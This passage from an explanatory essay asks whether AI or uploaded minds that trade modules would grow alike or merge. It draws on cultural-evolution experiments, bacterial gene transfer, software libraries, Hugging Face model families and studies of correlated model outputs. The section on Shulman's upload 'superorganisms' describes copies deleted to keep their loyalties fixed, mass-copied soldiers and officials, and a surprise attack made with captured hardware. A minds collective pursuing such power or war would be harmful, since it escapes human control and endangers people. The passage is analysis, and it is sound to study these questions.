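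An experiment described in *Foundations of the human 2015* (2015) also found faster progress in partially connected groups than in fully connected groups of the same total size. But people in groups made more complex things than people who worked alone for the same amount of time, so isolation alone doesn't help. People need enough separation to discover different things and enough contact to combine them. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) therefore argue in *Divide and conquer* that culture accumulates fastest when a population is divided to an intermediate degree. A small isolated group can lose a skill when the few people who have it die. Minds that can easily store modules would be less likely to lose skills this way, and might do best with more isolation than human groups do.

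These results would not apply to every problem. The experimenters designed the virus game to reward groups that followed two paths and then joined them. On a problem with only one useful path, separate pairs might repeat each other's work. Separation can also increase one kind of variety while reducing another. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, gave problems to networks of 16 people. In densely clustered networks, where a person's contacts mostly know each other, members gathered more diverse information but produced less diverse theories. Families of minds that mostly trade among themselves might likewise collect different facts but interpret them in the same way.

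A large population may partly make up for too much contact between minds. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on cultural evolution, concludes that cumulative culture is more likely in larger or partially connected groups. A trillion closely connected minds might therefore still find combinations that six people would miss, especially if at least a small fraction of them ignored the current favourite.

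It is less clear why any of those minds would volunteer. Derex and Boyd's students did not choose their connections, but modular minds might. A mind that searches for itself bears all its own failures, while its neighbours can wait and copy the result. But if everyone waits, soon there is nothing new to copy. Suppose a searcher always earns 2, and a copier earns 3 − 2q, where q is the share of minds that copy. The two earn the same when half the population copies. Some minds would then still search, but average earnings would be 2, the same as if nobody copied. Searchers would become more common if they could sell a new module before others got it for free.

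### Whether one large mind could keep the variety

One very large mind could get all these benefits of variety without independent minds if it could arrange them among its own parts. Millidge uses the term "internalisation gap" for the benefits of independent minds that a single larger mind could not reproduce internally. If the gap is zero, competition gives minds no reason to remain independent, however useful their differences are.

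The gap for the two trading modules would be zero or less. Independent minds settle at two-thirds A, where the average payoff is 1.67. A large mind that controlled all the traders could choose any mix. The average payoff is

p(3 − 2p) + (1 − p)(1 + p) = 1 + 3p − 3p²

This peaks at 1.75 when p = 1/2. The large mind would therefore earn 5 per cent more than the independent minds and use a more even mix of modules. Independent traders crowd into the large market because each ignores the losses it causes the others. A single owner would count those losses and move some traders elsewhere.

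A large mind could protect itself from shared faults by giving its parts different modules. It could also keep its parts in separate groups for a while and then let them exchange discoveries, as in the virus experiment. But some controller would have to decide which differences were worth keeping, and if it had a blind spot, it might end the search that would have revealed the mistake. Independent minds can keep pursuing an idea that everyone else thinks is foolish, as long as they have the resources to do it themselves. Millidge thinks this kind of exploration, outside any larger mind's control, may be a lasting reason for minds to stay independent.

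A 2025 comment on the forum LessWrong connects this problem to a broader disagreement about intelligence. One view, which the comment associates with the philosopher Nick Land, is that intelligence has great difficulty functioning without an outside process such as natural selection to correct it. Markets correct companies in a similar way. Managers may believe for years that their company is efficient, but if they are wrong, it will eventually go bankrupt and better companies will replace it. This kind of selection needs variety, so minds that merged would weaken the process that kept them competent.

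The same commenter attributes the opposite view to Yudkowsky, that intelligence is the most powerful process for improving things and needs nothing outside itself. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent mind could find its own errors and would gain much from bringing separate memories and selves together. The internalisation gap would be small, whereas on Land's view it would be large. The commenter suspects that such general beliefs determine most people's expectations about merging, even though one could instead work out what each party would gain or lose.

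Another commenter replied that whether intelligence needs outside correction doesn't settle whether AIs will have unified selves and long-term memories. Humans evolved under natural selection and still have both. A long memory helps a mind learn tasks that depend on what happened before, and an AI would benefit from this whether or not a market judged its work.

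## What bacteria, software and current AI models show

Bacteria, computer programs and AI models already take parts from others of their kind. Some parts have become almost universal in each population, but none of the populations has become uniform. In *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, Millidge expects AI systems, like bacteria, to adapt easily to change and reach a stable state in a very short time, because they can multiply quickly and exchange parts.

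### How bacteria exchange genes

A bacterium inherits most of its genes from the cell that divided to produce it. It can also acquire genes from cells that are not its ancestors, which biologists call horizontal gene transfer. *The advantages and disadvantages of horizontal gene transfer* (Vogan and Higgs, 2011) describes three routes. A cell can take in loose DNA from its surroundings, a virus can carry a gene from one cell to another, or a mobile piece of DNA can copy itself into a neighbouring cell. Horizontal transfer contributes 10 to 20 per cent of the protein-coding genes in most bacterial genomes, according to *Empirical Evidence That Complexity Limits Horizontal Gene Transfer* (Burch, Romanchuk and colleagues, 2023).

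When biologists began to compare whole genomes, they found that strains of one species often have different genes. *A Place for Viruses on the Tree of Life* describes how they therefore distinguished core genes, which every strain of a species has, from accessory genes, which only some strains have.

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* shows how large the second group can be. In 2009, Marie Touchon and her colleagues compared 20 strains, which averaged about 4,700 genes each. Only about 2,000 genes, less than half of a typical strain's total, were present in all 20. Together the strains had almost 18,000 genes, nearly four times as many as a typical strain. These figures depend on how many strains researchers compare, because adding a strain can shrink the shared core but not enlarge it, and can raise the total but not lower it. Later comparisons of thousands of strains have raised the total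 to tens of thousands of genes.

The genes that bacteria exchange most tend to be accessory genes, which only some strains have. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if exchange made bacteria alike. Accessory genes come and go, often by horizontal transfer, whereas strains have the same core genes mainly because they inherited them from a common ancestor.

An accessory gene stays in only some strains because it helps only in some environments. An antibiotic resistance gene may save a cell in a hospital patient, but it is a burden where there is no antibiotic. Vogan and Higgs note that a longer genome takes longer to copy, that making an unnecessary protein wastes resources, and that a new gene may land in the middle of an old one and break it. Bacteria are therefore like minds that can hold only a few modules, and minds with plenty of storage might not stay as varied.

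### Genes that depend on many others

Some genes move between species much more easily than others. *Horizontal gene transfer among genomes* (Jain, Rivera and Lake, 1999) found that operational genes, which do the cell's routine work, such as processing food, had moved between species extensively. Informational genes, which belong to the machinery that reads other genes and makes proteins from them, had seldom moved.

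Their explanation, the complexity hypothesis, is that the product of an informational gene usually has to work with many other proteins. A new host may lack those partners or have versions that don't fit. Biologists call the number of such interactions a gene's connectivity, which plays a similar role to K in the NK model.

Burch and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a large scale, using data from earlier sequencing of 74 species' genomes. Laboratories had cut the genomes into random fragments and inserted these into *E. coli*, which copied them as it grew. A gene that harmed *E. coli* would turn up less often in the surviving cells. They counted how often each gene appeared, corrected for its length and its position in the genome, and then compared 1,295 groups of matching genes from different species.

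Genes with more interactions transferred less well, as Jain and colleagues had predicted. So did genes that differed more from *E. coli*'s own version, and this difference mattered more for genes with many interactions. A foreign protein can apparently replace a native one that has many interactions if the two are similar enough. If modules behave in the same way, closely related minds could exchange even the modules that interact most with the rest of the mind, while distantly related minds could exchange only fairly independent ones. Minds would then grow more like others in their own family than like those outside it, as the experiments with merging neural networks also suggest.

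The effect of connectivity was small, however. It accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in how well genes transferred, and for only 2 per cent once Burch and colleagues allowed for what each gene does and how active it normally is. They think the lower figure is an underestimate, partly because the interactions of many proteins are still unknown. But among the best-connected genes, they saw no difference in kind between the ten that transferred best and the ten that transferred worst. The data also cover only genes with a counterpart in *E. coli*, so they provide little evidence about accessory genes that bring a completely new ability.

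Other tests have given conflicting results. Wellner, Lurie and Gophna (2007), in *Complexity, connectivity, and duplicability as barriers to lateral gene transfer*, found that transferred genes take part in fewer protein interactions, whereas *Gene transferability and sociality do not correlate with gene connectivity* reports no such link. An earlier experiment with 44 genes from a single donor species also found no effect of connectivity, though Burch and colleagues think it was too small to detect one.

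*Horizontal Gene Transfers in prokaryotes show differential preferences* reports that protein-making genes have moved between bacteria more often than genes for processing food, contrary to the original hypothesis. But the protein-making genes rarely moved between bacteria and archaea, single-celled organisms only distantly related to bacteria. This fits the finding that well-connected genes can move between relatives. On balance, the evidence supports the idea that interactions between parts hinder exchange, but not that they are the main barrier.

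### Whether early cells were individuals

Carl Woese, who identified archaea as a separate branch of life, thought that the earliest cells had no lasting lines of descent. His argument in *On the evolution of cells* (Woese 2002) starts from a difference in how often the genes for protein-making machinery have moved between species. The enzymes that attach the building blocks of proteins to carrier molecules work largely on their own, and their genes have moved often, even between distantly related species. The proteins of the ribosome, which joins the building blocks together, fit tightly with one another, and their genes have hardly moved at all.

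Woese then supposes that every part of an early cell was as loosely connected as those enzymes. Given enough time, genes from other cells could have replaced all of the cell's own genes. The cell would have had descendants, but nothing in them would have shown which cell they came from. *The Biological Big Bang model for the major transitions in evolution* quotes his earlier summary of this idea: "This communal ancestor has a physical history but not a genealogical one."

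As cells became more complex, their parts became more specialised and more dependent on each other, and foreign genes were less likely to fit. Woese proposed that at some point, which he called the Darwinian Threshold, cells became so integrated that they formed separate lineages. Species were possible only after that. Different types of cell would have crossed the threshold at different times, starting with bacteria.

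He saw a problem with this account. Free exchange would have made cells alike as it spread useful inventions, yet bacteria, archaea and the cells of animals and plants differ deeply. He proposed that their ancestors started from different designs and that exchange never fully erased the differences. Minds on different peaks in the NK model can stay different for a similar reason.

If Woese was right, cells began as collections of exchangeable parts and became individuals because integration made them work better. This is the opposite of what the argument about modular minds predicts for minds. Minds might also become more integrated if a planner and a memory that have adapted to each other outperform the best planner and the best memory from elsewhere. According to Woese, however, integration also makes a cell's basic design harder to change, until only trivial changes are possible. Cells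 had no designer, but engineers might avoid this problem in minds by keeping interfaces fixed while they improve the modules behind them.

#### A simulation of the threshold

Vogan and Higgs tested the proposal with a simulated population of 500 cells. Each cell has a list of genes, and its fitness is

w = (1 + s × number of different genes) / (1 + c × total number of genes)

where s is the benefit of each kind of gene and c is the cost of carrying any gene, including a duplicate. They set s to 0.1 and c to 0.01. A cell with 100 different genes then has a fitness of 11/2, or 5.5. A new kind of gene raises this to about 5.52, and a second copy of a gene it already has lowers it to about 5.47.

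Cells with higher fitness reproduce more often. Each time a cell reproduces, it may lose some genes by mistake and pick up random genes from other cells. The table shows the average number of genes picked up per new cell that gave the population the highest fitness, and the average that the population evolved towards when cells could inherit different rates.

| Chance of losing each gene per copy | Best transfer rate | Rate that evolved |
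|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | about 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.035 | about 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 0 | close to 0 |

Transfer lets a cell recover genes it has lost when copying is poor, but mostly brings duplicates when copying is good. The transfer rate that evolved was lower than the best rate, probably because a cell with an unusually good set of genes does better in the short run by keeping that set intact, even if the whole population would benefit from more exchange.

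Vogan and Higgs also sorted the cells into the two most distinct groups and divided the average distance between the groups by the average distance within them. The ratio was 1.54 with frequent transfer, which is low because the method always finds two groups, even if there is no real division. It rose to 4.66 as copying improved and transfer became rare. Accurate copying was enough to produce separate lineages in the model, which contains no interactions between genes, and computers copy almost perfectly.

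They fault Woese for not separating two possible effects of very frequent gene transfer. It could leave a population without distinct species, or it could split up a cell's genes before selection can act on them as a group. In their simulation, the first happened without the second. Even with frequent transfer, a cell had around 100 genes and typically picked up no more than one at a time, so nearly all of its genes came from one parent. Similarly, a society of minds might have no distinct families even though each mind kept most of its modules from year to year.

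#### Other objections to Woese

According to *Carl Woese*, a later article on his work, Woese believed that evolution was not Darwinian before the threshold. Vogan and Higgs reject this because natural selection was already at work in their simulated cells. Eugene Koonin, who reviewed their paper, praised the distinction between species and genomes but thought "Darwinian Threshold" was a very misleading name, since Darwin explained natural selection, not how species arise. *Darwin's goldmine is still open* objects that Woese hid the root of the tree of life behind a "veil of communal evolution". In Woese's scenario, early organisms were so similar that they could hardly compete.

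*The nature of the last universal common ancestor* estimates that the last common ancestor of all present life had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria, and an early immune system. Woese had proposed that cells stopped exchanging genes freely at about the time the main branches of life separated. Such an ancestor makes it less likely that cells were still simple enough for free exchange then, though the number of proteins doesn't show how tightly they worked together. His proposal remains a serious possibility about the distant past, but it is weak evidence about future minds.

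### Programs built from shared libraries

Programmers share code on purpose. A library is ready-made code that a program can load instead of containing its own version, for example to encrypt messages or work out dates. One of the largest collections of libraries is npm, which holds packages of JavaScript code. Packages often load other packages, which load others in turn.

Zimmermann and colleagues mapped these connections in *Small World with High Risks* (2019). Someone who installed an average npm package was also relying on 79 other packages and 39 people who maintained them. Some popular packages affected more than 100,000 others. Commercial software also relies on shared code. In 2024, the company Synopsys reported on its audits of more than 1,000 commercial code collections from the previous year. Open-source code, which anyone may reuse, appeared in 96 per cent of them and made up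 77 per cent of the total code.

Programmers even share modules that they could write themselves in a few minutes. Left-pad, for example, is 11 lines of code that add spaces or other characters to the start of a text. When its author withdrew it from npm in 2016, many much larger projects stopped installing properly because something they used relied on it. Programmers share such modules, and Bostrom's uploads outsource their arithmetic, because loading or renting a function takes less effort than producing it.

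Yet programs built from the same libraries do very different things. A banking app and a chess site may use the same code for passwords, dates and network connections. They differ in the data they store and in the code that determines when to call these libraries and what to do with the results. If 77 per cent of a million-line program came from elsewhere, its developers would still have written 230,000 lines and selected the other 770,000 from a huge supply. Twenty packages chosen from 1,000 can form about 3 × 10⁴¹ different sets, though many would make no sense.

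How far programmers converge also depends on the function. An encryption library takes a message and a key and returns a coded message, so it can serve almost any program, and a few libraries do most of the encryption. A framework for building web pages influences how developers organise the whole program. React, Angular and Vue have all stayed in use for years, partly because a team that switches may have to rewrite much of its code. The NK model would predict this difference, since encryption interacts much less with the rest of a program than a framework does.

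Many developers also fail to adopt a better version of a library they already use. Zimmermann and colleagues found that up to 40 per cent of npm packages relied on code with at least one publicly known security flaw. A free repaired version is often available, but updating takes time and may break something that works. Two programs that use the same library may therefore run different versions of it. The premise that minds will adopt the best module holds only if someone notices the improvement and thinks it is worth the trouble, which often doesn't happen in software.

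### Families of AI models

Hugging Face is a website where anyone can publish an AI model and others can build on it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected information on all 1.86 million models publicly available there and used it to draw family trees. A parent is a published model, and its children are versions that others made by training it further, adding a small module such as a LoRA, or compressing it.

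One tree begins with an IBM language model and contains 147 models in five generations. Only five of the original model's 18 children had further training. The other 13 were compressed copies, which store the same weights less precisely. The site therefore has fewer kinds of mind than it has models.

Laufer and colleagues studied how AI models inherit traits by comparing the labels and descriptions that developers attach to them, such as the task, languages and licence. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two models trained further from the same parent model resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

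Random changes would have the opposite effect, leaving siblings less like each other than like their parent. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes three of them at random to something new. Each child still shares seven traits with its parent, but two siblings share only 4.9 with each other on average. If both children instead make the same three changes, they share all ten. Developers who work separately must therefore often be changing their models in the same direction.

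Large base models usually support many languages, while their descendants tend to list only one or a few, most often English. Many developers specialise in the same language, so specialisation doesn't produce the variety one might expect. A child model has a different task from its parent in 23 per cent of cases and a different licence in about 15 per cent, and these changes also mostly run in one direction.

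Some of the similarity is superficial. About 30 per cent of derived models have descriptions containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", because common software tools write the descriptions. Models could also behave differently despite having almost identical descriptions, or have nearly the same weights but different descriptions. Laufer and colleagues did not examine the weights, so their results are better evidence of what developers want than of how alike the models are inside.

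Their trees also show how little is traded between families. A developer can merge models with different parents, but merges are much rarer than the other ways of making a new model. Most models get their weights from a single parent, just as a bacterium gets most of its genes from one parent. Laufer and colleagues expect that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all the models on the site might end up in one connected family. For now, Hugging Face mostly shows what happens when people copy whole minds and adjust them, as employers do to some extent in Hanson's economy of ems.

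### Similar answers from different models

Models can also produce similar outputs. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the 1,250 answers formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They concluded that models repeat themselves and each other, and warned that this could gradually narrow human creativity.

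Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, asking for metaphors about time and eleven other topics. Another language model then identified what time was compared to in each of the 750 answers on that topic. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent, a pickpocket in 16.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. The percentages overlap because some answers offered several metaphors.

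To measure the variety of the answers, Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number of metaphors:

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of metaphor i, and the sum runs over all the metaphors. Three equally common metaphors give an effective number of 3, while two with shares of 90 and 10 per cent give only about 1.4. For all the answers about time, the effective number was 6.23. But 132 answers offered several metaphors, and most of the rare metaphors appeared only in those answers. Among the answers that settled on a single metaphor, 85 per cent used the river and the effective number was 1.86.

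These answers contradict the claim that there are two main groups, but they don't vary much. Jiang and colleagues shared with their critics a set of answers from 43 other models, of which 90 per cent used the river metaphor and only about 3 per cent used weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated but dispute how typical this is, since time was among the least varied of their twelve topics.

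Schaeffer and colleagues also criticise Jiang and colleagues' general method of measuring similarity, which judged answers to the same question against answers to unrelated questions. Two answers about time will look alike next to an answer about cooking, even if they express different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues instead tested pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs still passed the original paper's threshold for strong similarity. Pairs that weren't chosen for expressing different ideas passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity was real. Neither team collected answers from people, who might also compare time to a river more often than to anything else.

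Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt to ask for more variety reliably produced more diverse answers. The models are evidently more alike in what they usually write than in what they can write. This matters for judging whether two minds are the same, because a habit that most minds share may hide differences that appear when someone asks for something else.

#### Making the same mistakes

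Shared mistakes can be better evidence of a common source than shared correct answers. Two good students will both write that 7 × 8 is 56, but if both write 54, they may have learned from the same faulty table. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests and a job-application screening task. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four choices, two models picking at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time.

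Models' mistakes were more alike if the models came from the same developer or used the same basic design. Mistakes were also more alike among more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs. Kim and colleagues conclude that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve.

Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues point out that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth than others and may attract better models. Suppose a model that gets a question wrong chooses one tempting answer 75 per cent of the time and the other two 15 and 10 per cent of the time. When two independent models both got it wrong, they would give the same answer 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 60 per cent, of the time. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that two models have a common origin.

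### Similarity without shared parts

According to the argument about modular minds, minds will become alike because they contain the same modules. Current models have at least three other reasons to be alike. They learn from much of the same text, including common metaphors such as time being a river. Their developers train them with similar methods and reward similar kinds of answers. Some models also learn from text that other models wrote, so a habit can spread between models without anyone copying weights.

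The 15 models in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment came from three rival companies, which do not normally share weights with each other. Copied parts might explain why two models from one company prefer the river, but probably not why models from all three do. The finding that accurate models from different developers make similar mistakes also suggests a cause other than shared parts.

Comparing models' mistakes could give a rough idea of how much shared parts make them alike. Suppose that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time if they are unrelated and 70 per cent if they have a common base, while chance alone would produce 33 per cent. Unrelated models would then agree 27 points more than chance, and models with a common base 37 points more. The 10-point difference would still be hard to interpret, because models with a common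 base have also learned from the same data. To separate the effect of the base from that of the data, researchers could train several models from scratch on identical data, starting from different random weights, and compare them with models that inherited a base. None of the studies above did this.

If data and training methods cause most of the similarity, a ban on exchanging modules would do little to keep minds different. They would need different experiences, or teachers who wanted different things from them. But sharing modules could make minds alike in ways that a common education does not. Two people who have read the same books can still have very different memories and habits, and those differences would disappear if they copied each other's brains part by part.

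### How future minds would differ from these examples

A bacterium that takes in foreign DNA cannot choose what it gets, which may be a useful gene, a duplicate, or a virus that kills it. When copying was poor in Vogan and Higgs's simulation, a transferred gene had at most about a 25 per cent chance of being useful, and only a few per cent when transfer was frequent. They conclude that cells with accurate copying should evolve barriers to foreign genes because they "cannot cherry-pick the best genes". A modular mind could cherry-pick, for example by testing modules on copies of itself. Exchange might then go much further than it has among bacteria, and accurate copying would not keep lineages separate as it did in the simulation. A mind could also refuse a useful module out of attachment to its old one.

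Programmers choose their libraries, but a program has no identity to lose when an update changes it or when it turns out to be identical to another program. Software is also varied largely because people want different things from it, such as games, payroll systems and maps. If modular minds ran most of the economy, their own wants would decide what got made. If they had also copied those wants from each other, they might have much less reason to build different things.

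AI models are closer to the minds in question, but developers and users make the choices for them. A model that nobody downloads can stay on Hugging Face for years without earning anything to cover its storage, so the large number of models there is weak evidence that variety would survive strong competition. An upload that had to pay for its own running time would be under much more pressure to replace its weaker parts.

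## When minds that share parts become one mind

A flask of bacteria descended from one cell can contain billions of nearly identical organisms. A human body contains about 30 trillion human cells of hundreds of kinds, which together form one organism. Sharing modules could likewise lead to many separate minds with the same modules, or to one mind with many different modules.

Suppose a thousand minds have ten modules each, and all 10,000 modules are different. If every mind adopts the ten best, there are still a thousand minds but only ten kinds of module. If the minds instead keep their own modules but let a single controller decide what everyone does, all 10,000 kinds remain, but there may be only one mind. A ban on copying modules would keep the minds from becoming alike, but it wouldn't keep them from merging under one controller.

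### Why cheaper communication could produce larger minds

Bostrom used Coase's theory of the firm to ask how much an upload would outsource, and Millidge uses it to ask how large a mind would become. He compares human minds, which can trade only through language, to a country with a single port that one ship may leave each day. With faster connections, minds could specialise and trade for the abilities they lacked, as countries do when shipping is cheap.

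But faster connections also make it easier to run a large mind. A mind should buy an ability only if dealing with a supplier costs less than coordinating that ability internally. Better technology can reduce both costs. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Cost of dealing with a supplier | Cost of coordinating within one mind | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow communication | 10 | 14 | Buy |
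| Fast communication that mostly helps trade | 2 | 5 | Buy |
| Fast communication that mostly helps coordination | 5 | 2 | Merge |

Telephones and the internet made it much easier to hire strangers, yet firms and states grew larger than had once been possible. As Millidge points out, the economy did not break up into tiny firms that contract with each other for everything.

The difficulty of dealing with a supplier also depends on the job. A mind that wanted to outsource its research would have to find a good researcher, explain years of background and check results it might not understand. It would also need the researcher to care about the problem, because nobody can specify an original discovery in advance. Arithmetic is easier to outsource because the task is quick to describe and the answer is easy to check. Companies similarly buy standard products from one another but hire employees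 for open-ended work. Minds might therefore trade narrow modules freely and merge only with partners whose judgement they relied on.

Millidge thinks the difference between trading and merging would disappear if both costs fell almost to zero. An economy of minds that could make any deal instantly would behave much like one enormous firm. He mentions a present-day worry that index funds, which own shares in many competing companies, may lead those companies to act alike. But close trading partners do not always become one agent. Two companies can depend on each other completely and still have owners who want different things, and either can look for a new partner if the terms get worse.

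Parts of a supermind would not have that freedom. The supermind would set their goals, control their resources and decide how they could change as they learned. Their skills would move into modules small enough to store and send. A submind, which is a mind inside the supermind, might be little more than a controller that loads the right modules for its task.

### The comparison with cells in a body

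Millidge compares this change to the evolution of many-celled bodies. A liver cell is far more specialised than a typical bacterium, but it cannot find its own food or produce a new animal. Its single-celled ancestors could live and reproduce alone. The body as a whole can still do both, so self-sufficiency has moved from the cell to the body.

This agrees with a standard account in biology. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry pointed out that after many of the great changes in the history of life, organisms that had reproduced independently could reproduce only as part of a larger whole. For example, cells formed animals, and some insects formed colonies in which most members never breed.

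But biologists usually put less weight on communication than on conflict. A larger unit will break down if its parts do better by competing with each other. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, says when natural selection favours helping another organism at a cost to oneself:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the other organism has as a result, and r is how closely the two are related. Between full siblings r is ½, so natural selection favours giving up one offspring only if the sibling has more than two extra offspring as a result. Between genetically identical cells r is 1, so more than one extra offspring is enough. Nearly all the cells in a human body descend from one fertilised egg, which helps to explain why most of them work and die without leaving descendants.

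In 2013, Roberta Fisher and her colleagues compared species whose cell groups are always clones with species whose groups can include unrelated cells. The clonal species had more types of cell and were more likely to have sterile ones. Their cells were also more likely to have lost the ability to live alone. When food runs out, cells of the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* gather, and about a fifth of them die to form a stalk that lifts the others. Unrelated cells can join the group, and some strains exploit this by supplying less than their share of the stalk.

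Easy communication may not be enough to produce a supermind. Bacteria have long exchanged genes and chemical signals, yet most still live as single cells. Minds would also need a way to stop their parts from working against each other. This might be easier for a supermind than it was for evolution, because a supermind could write its subminds' goals directly. Millidge expects it to rely on very strong alignment, meaning that it makes sure its parts share its goals, much as a body suppresses cells that start to multiply at its expense. Bodies sometimes fail at this. One cancer that began in a single dog has been spreading between dogs for thousands of years.

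Partners of different kinds can also merge. The mitochondria that supply most of a human cell's energy descend from free-living bacteria. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands. Most of their ancestors' other genes disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus. The biologist David Queller called mergers of this kind egalitarian, and mergers of close relatives fraternal. A planning module and a memory module from rival companies would be more like the bacterium and its host, while copies of one upload would be more like the cells of a body.

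### Groups of copied minds

Copies of an upload might act as one agent even if they aren't directly connected. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) uses "superorganism" for a group of related uploads, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims.

A superorganism could save the state of an upload at its best, rested and interested in its work. For each short job, the group would start a copy from that saved state and delete it when the job was done. Suppose an ordinary upload averages 40 per cent of its best performance over a day because it gets tired and has to sleep. A series of fresh copies would then do 2.5 times as much work on the same computer. If a job required a lot of background reading, the group could save a new state after the reading and make copies from that.

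The group could also test different teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the copies that learned best and delete the rest. An upload that cared mainly about its own survival would refuse to take part in any of this.

Deletion would also keep the group's values stable. Copies normally become less alike as they have different experiences, but a copy that exists for only a day has little time for its values to change. Shulman imagined billions of copies of a mind in one trusted state serving as soldiers, officials and police, each replaced before its loyalties could change.

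Some people might accept such a life. Shulman cites a survey in which philosophers were asked about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives. Someone who agreed might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might see it as death but accept it for a cause, as soldiers do. The survey is only indirect evidence, because it didn't cover whether a person survives in a copy made earlier, without the memories that deletion would erase.

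Competition would favour superorganisms. If copying had pushed wages down to the cost of running an upload, even a modest advantage in productivity would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for computers. They might also be more willing to fight. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack, but only by losing 90 per cent of its own population. Attacking would be a disaster for people who care about their own lives, but a superorganism could replace its losses with copies running on captured hardware.

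Hanson disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He pointed out that evolution and human organisations have often produced strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. A team is usually more united than a company, and a company more than a nation. He saw no reason why copied minds would go straight from united teams to a united civilisation. He also thought property and contracts could achieve most of the gains without requiring devotion. For example, an upload could agree before it was copied that the copy would end when it could no longer pay for its computer.

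Hanson's objection about specialisation is the one that matters most for modular minds. Suppose a superorganism has to do three jobs. An all-round copy scores 7 at each, for a total of 21. Three copies that each specialise in a different job score 10 apiece, for a total of 30, so resetting them all to the all-round copy would lose 9 points. Hanson doubted that the specialists could easily merge what they had learned into one mind. But if their skills were separable modules, the group could keep the skills and still reset the values. Trade in modules would therefore remove one of the obstacles to Shulman's superorganisms, provided the skills did not bring values with them.

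Such a group would combine the two outcomes described at the start. Its members would have nearly the same values and memories, and they would act as one.

### Networked and combined minds

In *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds* (2022), a talk based on work with the philosopher Luke Roelofs, Sebo describes two closer kinds of connection. Networked minds can pass mental states to each other directly, for example when one mind puts an experience into another's memory. Combined minds have some of the very same mental states, because they overlap or because one is built out of others.

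Sebo's human example of networked minds is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins whose brains are joined by a bridge of tissue. They report seeing through each other's eyes and thinking each other's thoughts. Zohny and Savulescu, in *When Two Become One* (2024), add that Krista reacts when Tatiana eats certain foods Krista dislikes, and that each twin can tell where someone has touched the other. The twins also report an inner conversation, but nobody has tested this.

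As an example of combined minds, Sebo suggests a person with several personalities that have different feelings but share some beliefs. Another example is two friends on a walk. Each intends to walk if the other does, and these two intentions make up a joint intention that belongs to the pair.

Whether minds that use the same module are combined depends on how they use it. If A and B each run a copy of one planner, their planning may be identical, but it happens separately in each mind. If they both rent time on a single running planner that makes one decision for both of them, that decision is part of both minds. Bostrom's uploads, which rent their executive modules, could become combined minds in this way, though a supplier might prevent it by handling each customer's planning separately.

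Lyreskog and colleagues separate "weak" collective minds, in which people only work together through an interface, from "strong" ones that form a new joint entity. Existing technology is a long way from the strong kind. In a 2019 experiment called BrainNet, two people watched a game like Tetris and decided whether to rotate a falling block. Equipment read their decisions from their brain activity and sent them by magnetic brain stimulation to a third person, who could not see the screen and made the final decision. Each signal meant only "rotate" or "don't rotate", so the three people shared much less than friends do in conversation.

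Sebo thinks two minds can be partly separate and partly one. He compares a self to a centre of gravity, the point around which an object's weight is balanced. An arm, a person and a human pyramid each have one. Similarly, it may be useful to treat a submind, the mind it belongs to and a group of such minds as agents at the same time. Each might also matter morally.

This affects how to count the benefits of merging. When two minds share a pleasure, Sebo leans towards counting it as one pleasure rather than two. On this view, a million minds joined so completely that they had a single pleasure would contain no more pleasure than one mind, unless the connection made the pleasure stronger or led to other pleasures.

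Sebo also argues that connected minds still owe each other respect as long as they have separate beliefs or aims. Suppose someone is sober by day but wants to drink at night. Sebo thinks the day-self should seek a compromise with the night-self and use force only as a last resort, whereas many philosophers would treat this as one person's problem of self-control. On his view, a supermind would have duties to its own parts.

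### Sovereignty

A supermind could ignore those duties more easily if its parts had no sovereignty, Millidge's term for having features that no other agent can rewrite at will. A mind can be sovereign over its goals without being sovereign over its memories. Persuasion doesn't violate sovereignty, because it may fail.

Humans have a great deal of sovereignty because nobody knows how to rewrite a brain. Millidge thinks this sovereignty is part of what people mean by being an individual, and that it explains why brainwashing seems dehumanising. Language models have no sovereignty in relation to their developers, who can change both their weights and the text they are working from.

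Suppose a supermind makes a specialist to study the ocean beneath the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. It gives the specialist a combination of modules that no other submind has, and the specialist spends ten years learning things nobody else knows. The specialist is now unlike any other mind and has lasted a decade, but it isn't sovereign, because the supermind could change the specialist's goals at any time, or absorb its discoveries and shut it down. Millidge regards a mind like this as a shadow of the supermind.

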